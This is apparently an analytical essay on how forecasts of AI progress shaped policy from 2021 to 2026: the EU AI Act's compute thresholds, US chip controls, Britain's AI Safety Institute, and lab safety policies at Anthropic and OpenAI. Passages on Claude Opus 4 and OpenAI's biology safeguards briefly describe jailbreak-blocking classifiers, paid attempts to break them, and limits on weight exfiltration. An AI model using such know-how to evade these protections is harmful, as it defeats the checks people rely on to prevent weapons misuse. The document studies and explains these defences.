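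Writing the duties for general-purpose models later probably did little to postpone them. They have applied since August 2025, earlier than most of the rules for high-risk uses, and would have had to wait for the Act to pass even if the Commission had written them in 2021. The main loss was drafting time. Two more years might have produced a better test of which models were dangerous than a single number for computing power, although Liang's objection suggests that drafters in 2021 would have struggled to find one.

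The case that the Commission missed a decision is only moderately strong. GPT-3 was public, but the best-documented warnings came four months after the proposal. The case is stronger for the Slovenian draft. By November 2021 the warnings were in the consultation responses, they were specific enough to be proved wrong, and the Council had the power to act on them. The Council could have included a clause allowing the Commission to add detailed rules later. This would have had almost no downside and made sense even if the warnings were unlikely to be right. The Council didn't agree to something similar until December 2022.

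### Chip controls before ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. ChatGPT appeared eight weeks later and GPT-4 the following March, so public excitement over them cannot have caused the decision.

Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained the thinking in a speech three weeks earlier. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A fixed limit on chip performance widens the lead automatically if chips keep improving. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a country limited to 2022 chips would be using chips a quarter as fast as the best by 2026 and a sixteenth as fast by 2030. The policy therefore depended on a forecast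 that computing power would matter more to military and economic strength than it did in 2022.

Officials did not predict when any AI capability would arrive, and they did not publicly mention AGI as a reason for the rule. When the Commerce Department announced it, officials cited China's military modernisation, its surveillance of its own citizens and its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, which was a Chinese plan rather than an American forecast. A broad expectation about computing was among the stated reasons for the controls, but there is hardly any evidence that an AI timeline influenced them. Washington had also been restricting Huawei and Chinese supercomputing centres for years, so it might well have tightened the rules on chips anyway.

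The expectation about computing has held up. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The rule was easier to get around than its designers had hoped. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with others, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its leading chip with slower connections. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023, but in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip well above the original limits.

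### Britain's taskforce and institute

Britain's first step, by contrast, was largely a reaction to products already in public use. In April 2023, six weeks after GPT-4's release, the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. Its stated aims were to build British capability in these models and to encourage their safe use, including in public services. Those aims are consistent with a government that had seen ChatGPT and worried about being left behind.

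The taskforce's purpose changed within two months. In May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that spring that companies were racing towards "God-like AI" and should slow down. Also in June, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, told a television interviewer that the models he expected in two years' time could pose threats capable of killing many people.

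Clifford's remark is the clearest dated forecast of AI capabilities by anyone close to the decision. No such attack had happened by June 2025, but he was predicting what the models would make possible, which is much harder to check.

On 26 October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in extreme and unlikely cases, people might lose control of it. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. The Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints, but gave none of them a probability. A week later, at a summit in Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

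These are stated reasons, and they concern future models more than ChatGPT. The institute's purpose also reflected how little its founders trusted forecasts. The government wanted it to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances, mainly by testing new models. It cost about £100 million, which could be worth spending even if the probability of serious harm was fairly low, so the lack of an agreed probability didn't matter much. Sunak also had a political motive, since a summit gave Britain a prominent role after Brexit. That motive alone could explain the summit, but a government that only wanted prominence could have held the summit without creating the institute. The institute survived a change of government and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

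### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had similarly mixed causes. In July he had predicted more technological change in the next ten years, or even the next few, than in the previous fifty. But when Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, explained the president's interest to the Associated Press, he mostly described things Biden had already seen and heard: fake images of himself and his dog, bad poetry and cloned voices. Reed added that the villainous AI in a *Mission: Impossible* film had given Biden more to worry about.

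Most of Biden's executive order on AI dealt with current problems such as fraud, discrimination and jobs. It also required companies to tell the government about any future model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. No publicly known general-purpose model had reached 10²⁶ when Biden signed the order, so the main reporting rule applied only to models that companies were expected to build.

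### Compute thresholds as forecasts

The EU set a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test it adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, as Fortune (2023) reported when negotiators agreed the deal. The Commission can also apply these requirements to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

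Both thresholds are forecasts of the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American threshold implied that only its successors might need this kind of scrutiny, while the European one implied that GPT-4 might already need it. Neither government could be sure, because compute predicts a model's average error well but its individual abilities poorly, as OpenAI's attempts to forecast GPT-4 had shown. Compute was still a practical measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

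Fixed compute thresholds become less selective as developers train models with more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, calculated how such growth would change the number of models above each threshold.

A simplified version of their method needs only two more inputs. First, each tenfold range of model size has received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it (between 8 and 12.6 times). Since each model in the higher range also uses about ten times as much compute, the number of models in each range must be about the same. Second, Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year in the top range, within a factor of ten of the largest.

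The largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 0.7 of a tenfold step above the EU's line, so about 15 × 0.7, or 10, new models should have passed it that year. Fivefold growth adds another 0.7 of a step each year, and another 10 or so models to the yearly count:

| Year | Largest training run (FLOP) | New models over 10²⁵ | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 10 |
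| 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 21 | 31 |
| 2025 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 31 | 62 |
| 2026 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 42 | 104 |

The total for 2024 is close to the roughly 30 models Kumar and Manning counted in April 2025. The later rows may be somewhat high, since the largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Continuing the table gives about 220 models by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median is lower, at 165 (90% interval 103 to 306), because they assume slower growth and expect companies to spend more of their compute on running models.

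With fivefold annual growth, raising the threshold tenfold would only postpone this by about 17 months. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. That would keep the number of models captured each year at about 14 to 16, which is convenient for a regulator with a fixed staff. But each generation of models would also escape scrutiny as soon as larger ones appeared, even if the older models were still dangerous.

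Better algorithms create the opposite problem by reducing the compute that a given ability requires. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate for leading models in Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. DeepSeek's December 2024 model matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests, although it took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional and misses some that have the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023.

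### What became of the two lines

The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had almost no time to have an effect. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the threshold on 20 January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out the next month. Companies may have reported some training runs before then, but no public list of them exists. The Biden administration had also used 10²⁶ in a January 2025 rule on exports of chips and model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned in May. California adopted the same threshold in its law on frontier models later that year.

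The EU's compute threshold has lasted longer, though few people defend it in its current form. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to spare their own companies, and that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission can revise it without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a decision, and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

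The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Its AI Office has more than 125 staff by Uuk's count, but only 36 were in the unit that evaluates models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The table's total of about 100 models overstates the unit's workload, because some of those models are not on sale in Europe and those released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Kumar and Manning had warned in 2025 that governments which underestimated the number of models would hire too few people to check them. The Commission had more than a year to act on this public and specific forecast. By October 2026 it was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

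### Specialists and public forecasts

Some funders of AI policy work think public forecasts and warnings deserve little credit for any of this. They attribute most of the progress to a few dozen specialists who had worked on the details for years, mostly out of public view.

The chip controls are the best evidence that policy research influenced government decisions. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2019, joined the White House in 2021. Saif Khan, who had written the centre's studies of how the United States and its allies could restrict chipmaking equipment, was on the National Security Council staff by the time the rule came out. Neither fact proves that the studies caused the decision. But Khan was one of the people who made the policy, and there was no public campaign that could explain it instead.

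Specialists also seem to have shaped the executive order. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a research organisation that Matheny was by then running, had helped to draft it. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. The order used the same figure, but this is limited evidence of the paper's influence, because officials who wanted a round number just above the training compute of the largest existing models would have picked 10²⁶ whether or not they had read it.

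Public events explain the timing better, at least in 2023. Sunak and Biden both acted within a year of ChatGPT's release, and Hogarth got his job after publishing a warning in a newspaper. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI in her annual speech that September, so she or her staff had at least read it. The policy writer Anton Leicht has questioned whether the campaigns of 2023 were wise, but that is a separate question from whether politicians heard them.

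The two groups are also hard to separate. FLI lobbied quietly over the wording of the AI Act for two years, but it also organised the 2023 public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The specialists' work contained forecasts too. Khan's studies mattered only if advanced chips would be decisive for AI, and whoever suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations must have expected models to reach it.

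The AI Act offers the fairest comparison, because FLI was asking for much the same thing before and after ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2022, lobbying had helped bring general-purpose systems into the Council's draft, but the draft left the details for later. A year later, the institutions agreed on binding duties to test the most capable models and report incidents, despite opposition from the EU's three largest economies. FLI still did not get the independent pre-release assessment it had requested in May 2022.

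## Laboratories that tied safeguards to forecasts of dangerous capabilities, 2023–2026

Governments chose compute thresholds because they had no better way to guess which models would be dangerous. The companies that train the models can test them, and since 2023 the leading companies have published *frontier safety policies*, which tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of a rewrite of its policy (Anthropic, 2026).

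### Why a test result comes too late

Such a policy centers on a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold, called "High", for biology and chemistry.

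Nobody can directly test whether a model would help novices build weapons, since that would mean watching them try. Companies instead use substitute tests, such as questions about handling viruses, and look for ones that a model should pass before it becomes dangerous. Passing them is a warning that the model may be close to the threshold.

Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for that warning won't have them ready in time. Suppose a company needs eight months to build its protections and finishes a stronger model every four months. If it waits until a test shows that a new model is over the threshold, it must either release the model unprotected or hold it back for eight months while rivals release two of theirs. To avoid both, it has to start work while its current model is still below the threshold, because it expects the model after next to cross it.

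A rough forecast is good enough for this purpose. Starting early takes some engineering time, most of which the company would have to spend later anyway, whereas starting late means a long delay or a dangerous release. In the cost-loss rule, *C* is small compared with *L*, so the company should start even if it thinks the threshold is probably still some way off.

To ensure enough warning, Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would raise the alarm while the threshold was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away. How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, uses a ninefold rise in a year as an example of normal progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, which by the same reckoning means an 81-fold rise in a year, the buffer would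 last about five months.

Anthropic soon found that it couldn't measure the buffer. In the October 2024 entry of its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area around the sixfold figure, because its methods could not give confident predictions. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead, and it rewrote the policy to ask for informal estimates. The policy's central forecast has depended on judgement since then.

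### OpenAI's fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI made its largest safety commitment of the year. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such *superintelligence* seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". It gave no probability, and added in a footnote that it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop and had therefore chosen to prepare for the harder case. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured to the work over the same four years, without tying the commitment to any capability threshold or test.

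The forecast is a direct, stated reason for the pledge, because the date, the deadline and the resources all appear in one announcement. But the announcement was also a job advertisement, and a large pledge would have helped to recruit researchers even if nobody had worked out what the problem required.

Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 people, after both of its leaders resigned. Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and all of them said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the sources said its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to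 the newsletter Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's share was around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The pledge was so vague that a breach would be hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the final year. Under the last reading, OpenAI had until 2027 to deliver. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, which it called its "chief" bet, so other teams' work could in principle count. Growth in OpenAI's total compute doesn't explain the gap, because even if the total had doubled by the time the team closed, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the new total, five times the upper figure in the *New Yorker*.

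The forecast therefore seems to have changed who worked on what, but not how OpenAI divided its chips. Kahn's sources thought that after Sutskever's break with Altman in November 2023, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share, although one said the shortage had existed from the start. The team was preparing for the end of the decade, but every three months it had to compete for chips with products due much sooner, and no event, such as a test result, would have obliged anyone to give it priority.

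### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to strengthen the protections on its Claude Opus 4 model because of a forecast, and it recorded its reasoning at the time. When it released the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, it judged that model far enough below the weapons threshold to need only standard protections. But the model had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected its successors to be near or over the threshold soon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected their first version to need a lot of correction.

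Opus 4 came out in May with those protections. It had scored clearly higher than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined whether it was over the threshold, but the policy requires the stronger protections unless the company can show that a model is sufficiently far below it. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had improved less and did not get them.

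To prevent misuse, Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material about weapons. They mainly guard against *universal jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's training to refuse. To prevent theft, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. For example, a thief who could copy only a megabyte a second without raising an alarm would need more than eleven days to steal a one-terabyte model.

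This reason is on record, and it passes the hoop test of timing, since Anthropic described the possibility when it launched the earlier model. The forecast was not the only cause. Anthropic had said in October 2024 that its teams were building these safeguards, so after Sonnet 3.7 it decided to use them before it had to. The test results for Opus 4 also mattered, because they would have made it hard to justify a release under the old protections. Without the forecast, Anthropic would most likely have delayed the release by some months or built the classifiers in a hurry. Instead, it was able to test the classifiers on Sonnet 3.7 by paying outsiders to try to break them.

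Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That argument is reasonable for novices with weapons, but it would have been just as reasonable a year earlier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the launch, accused the company of a wider retreat. Only the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it could not meet it before the release.

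Nobody has established whether the forecast was right. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that because its models now passed most of the quick tests, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It added that passing the tests did not show the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

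### OpenAI's warning about biology

A month after Opus 4, OpenAI publicly made a similar forecast. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), dated 18 June, said the company expected upcoming models to reach its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected this of "some of the successors" of o3, but gave no date (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025).

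OpenAI's policy forbids releasing a High model until the company is confident that it has reduced the risks enough. It had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3, which was below the High threshold. Monitors looked for suspicious biological requests across its products and blocked unsafe answers, and human reviewers examined some cases. This early use exposed problems in the human review, which OpenAI says it fixed. The company also trained models to give the public general explanations of laboratory work without step-by-step instructions, hired experts to attack the safeguards, and planned a meeting of government researchers and non-profit groups for July.

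The forecast came true within weeks. In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. The prediction was easier than it sounds, because a company forecasting its own next model has usually seen part of it already. OpenAI also chose the classification itself, without establishing that the model had actually crossed the threshold. Still, a company deciding when to build safeguards needs this kind of insider forecast, made a few weeks or months ahead.

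### What the danger might be worth

Neither company said how likely it thought a disaster was. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the most detailed public estimate. The institute, which says it has informed some companies' policies, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their answers would change if AI systems gained particular abilities, and again if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

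One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The safeguards were of two kinds. Companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and governments would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. The median expert's answers, with the smallest number of deaths per year that each implies on average, were:

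| Situation | Yearly risk | Expected deaths per year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI abilities | 0.3% | 300 |
| With AI matching top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| With that ability and both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% | 400 |

These are conditional forecasts, so they can be used directly in the cost-loss rule. The safeguards lower the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points, which avoids at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. If a government values a life at $10 million, the two safeguards together are worth paying up to $11 billion a year for, and more if the typical epidemic would kill more people than the minimum. The forecast reduction in risk is a judgement by people who have never seen the event they were asked about, and it could easily be several times too high or too low. Even if the reduction were a tenth as large, screening DNA orders and running classifiers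 would probably be good value.

Most of the forecasters expected AI to reach this ability after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, the institute then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

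The experts' estimates may not apply quite so literally, because they were picturing a world after 2030, and the same score in 2025 may imply less about what else AI can do. They may also have misjudged the date because the test was easier for a language model than they assumed, in which case passing it is weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic's ambiguous trial also suggests that answering written questions is different from keeping a virus alive in a laboratory. But the error in the date does not invalidate the other half of the forecast, so an official who distrusted every timeline could still use the comparison between 1.5% and 0.4%.

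The institute published the study in July 2025, after Anthropic had added safeguards to Opus 4 and OpenAI had issued its warning, so the study cannot have caused either decision unless the companies saw the results early. It is still relevant to what those decisions could achieve, because the 0.4% figure assumes that DNA suppliers also screen their orders, which no AI company can bring about alone. OpenAI called for stronger screening in the same post as its forecast.

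### Mythos and the length of a head start

In early April 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, but did not make it generally available. In the report published with the model, Anthropic attributed this decision to the "large increase in capabilities" over its previous model. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic planned to try out new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything as strong as Mythos, according to a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

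Anthropic held Mythos back because of a measurement, but a forecast of when other companies would have similar models determined how long the restriction could be useful. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A five-year lead would have given a few dozen partners ample time to work through the world's software, but with a lead of only a month, restricting Mythos would have achieved very little.

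Anthropic used the forecast to justify expanding the programme by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, mostly ones whose software many others depend on. The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them was now the slow part. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need access to the most advanced tools, but only about 200 had it, with perhaps six months left. On those figures, the restricted programme could protect the most important software but not most of the rest, so the forecast supported a wider release as soon as Anthropic could make one safe.

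On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards robust enough for a wider release. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a Mythos-level model for general use, with safeguards to stop people using it to break into systems or ask about sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Either the safeguards were much closer to completion than the earlier statement suggests, or Anthropic accepted weaker ones than it had described. The forecast about rivals may have made it more willing to accept weaker safeguards, but Anthropic has not drawn that connection in any document it has published.

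The range that Anthropic gave runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

### The same reason for opposite decisions

Anthropic had rewritten its policy before Mythos, partly because AI was improving so quickly. On 24 February 2026 it dropped its original commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI, told *Time* that "with the rapid advance of AI" it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

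Anthropic itself gave more weight to other reasons. Its tests could not settle whether a model was over a threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies to act. Governments, particularly in Washington, had become more interested in competition than in safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company, since researchers at RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this had not yet happened, so it was giving up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals.

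GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company added regular public reports on risk and a list of dated safety goals that it would grade but did not promise to meet. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not follow, but many people had understood the old version as a promise to pause regardless. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

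The remaining promise to pause depends on more forecasting than before. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. A company that expects many others to match its best model within a year will seldom have that evidence. Anthropic has also promised to delay if its competitors all have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

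Anthropic defines "highly capable" partly by the pace of AI progress. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company sees or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In July Anthropic added that it would not count cases where AI research only made up for a slowdown from other causes. Outsiders could find that hard to check, because they would have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help.

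Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. In October Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the speed of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

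Much the same forecast, that models would soon be considerably more capable, had therefore led Anthropic to three different decisions. It added safeguards early in 2025. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitment to pause, and in November it paused. These decisions could not have been predicted from the forecast alone. Anthropic's expectations of its competitors and its view of how dangerous the models already were must have mattered at least as much.

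### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The record up to then supports them. OpenAI did not deliver the promised fifth of its compute, which its product teams also wanted. Anthropic did protect Opus 4, and later said it had done so "at reasonable costs". Its researchers found that an early version of the classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, which is noticeable but a much smaller burden than not releasing the model. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which might have kept it from releasing a model, before the commitment applied.

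Anthropic has also met some of the dated goals that replaced it, and these seem compatible with its commercial interests. In February 2026 the company said that by January 2027 it would build a system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. It finished the system in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company had expressed moderate confidence at the outset, so the promise wasn't trivial, but it helped the company sell its models safely.

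The objection depends on the burden of a safeguard being fixed, but a good forecast reduces it. Protecting Opus 4 was manageable largely because Anthropic had been building the classifiers for at least seven months. If it had started when the test results came in, it would have had to hold back its best model to keep the same promise, and it might well have found a reason not to. OpenAI's biology safeguards were similarly easy to apply by July 2025 because they were already running on o3. A policy that gets a company to prepare early can therefore change what the company does without forcing a painful choice.

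The stronger evidence against the objection is that Anthropic twice gave up sales when no written rule required it to. It kept Mythos off the general market for about two months, and it paused new releases in November after removing the commitment that might have required the pause. Both decisions may have had commercial advantages that outsiders can't see, since a restricted model attracts attention and large models are expensive to run. Anthropic had refused to promise to pause alone, and it may not have to, because OpenAI also wants to slow the pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. How much the November pause costs Anthropic depends on how long it lasts and on whether competitors release stronger models in the meantime.

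## Forecasts of demand behind data centres and power plants, 2024–2026

When Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, it had committed to pay about $900 billion, mostly for compute. AI companies make such commitments years before they know how much they will sell, because chips, buildings and power plants take a long time to order and build. Their customers rarely commit for as long. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver.

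### What it costs to buy too much or too little

In a podcast interview on 18 September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why he would rather buy too much (Zuckerberg and Heath, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*, 2025). He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*), and said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But he thought the greater risk was building too slowly, which would leave a company "out of position" on the most important technology in history if superintelligence came sooner than expected (Briefly, *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'*).

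His argument fits the cost-loss rule. Suppose being late would cost Meta $2 trillion, roughly its whole market value at the time, and an extra $200 billion of spending would prevent that loss. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of early superintelligence were above 10%. Like OpenAI's 2017 estimate of what AGI would cost, his argument is based on the prospect of AGI rather than next year's demand for AI.

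This is a stated reason, and other motives could explain much of the spending. Meta also uses AI chips to choose advertisements and posts, so it would get some value from them even if superintelligence never arrived. Two weeks before the interview, Zuckerberg had announced at a White House dinner that Meta planned to spend $600 billion in the United States through 2028. A microphone later picked up his remark to President Trump that he hadn't been sure "what number you wanted to go with". The figure is therefore poor evidence of what he thought superintelligence would require.

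Dario Amodei was more worried about buying too much compute. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more if he expected extremely capable AI within a few years. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and he said a company that bought compute expecting that growth to continue could go bankrupt if it was off by just one year.

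Both men expected very capable AI soon, but Amodei based his purchases on a forecast of demand. He also had less room for error than Meta, which could pay for a mistake out of its advertising profits.

A small example shows why they might choose differently. Suppose a company uses compute that costs $10 billion a year and earns $20 billion from it, close to Anthropic's ratio in mid-2026. It must decide now how much compute to have in two years, when demand may be the same as today, twice as high or three times as high. It has to pay for compute whether or not anyone uses it. Ignoring all other costs, its yearly profit in billions of dollars would be:

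| Compute ordered | Demand stays the same | Demand doubles | Demand triples | Average if all three are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's amount | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Twice as much | 0 | 20 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Three times as much | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Ordering twice as much is best on average. The third $10 billion of compute brings in $20 billion if customers need it, so it is worth ordering only if the chance that demand will triple is above 50%. A company that put the chances at 10%, 30% and 60% should order three times as much, for an average profit of $20 billion. But it would have a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, and a company that couldn't survive that loss should order less.

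The faster a company expects to grow, the more a delay costs. If it orders ten times today's compute and the growth comes a year late, it spends $100 billion that year but takes in $20 billion.

A company can also order less compute than it may need and rent the rest at short notice. Suppose that short-term compute costs 50% more, so that the amount that costs $10 billion under a long contract costs $15 billion. Ordering only today's amount then yields $10 billion, $15 billion or $20 billion, depending on demand. The average is $15 billion, the same as for ordering twice as much. The option to rent makes it less costly to order cautiously, as long as compute is still available to rent when demand is high.

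### Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute

Anthropic rented a lot of computing capacity at short notice in 2026. On 2 November it added its third-quarter results to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Revenue had grown to $17.0 billion, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a $974 million profit in the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute costs rose from 48% to 58% of revenue (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

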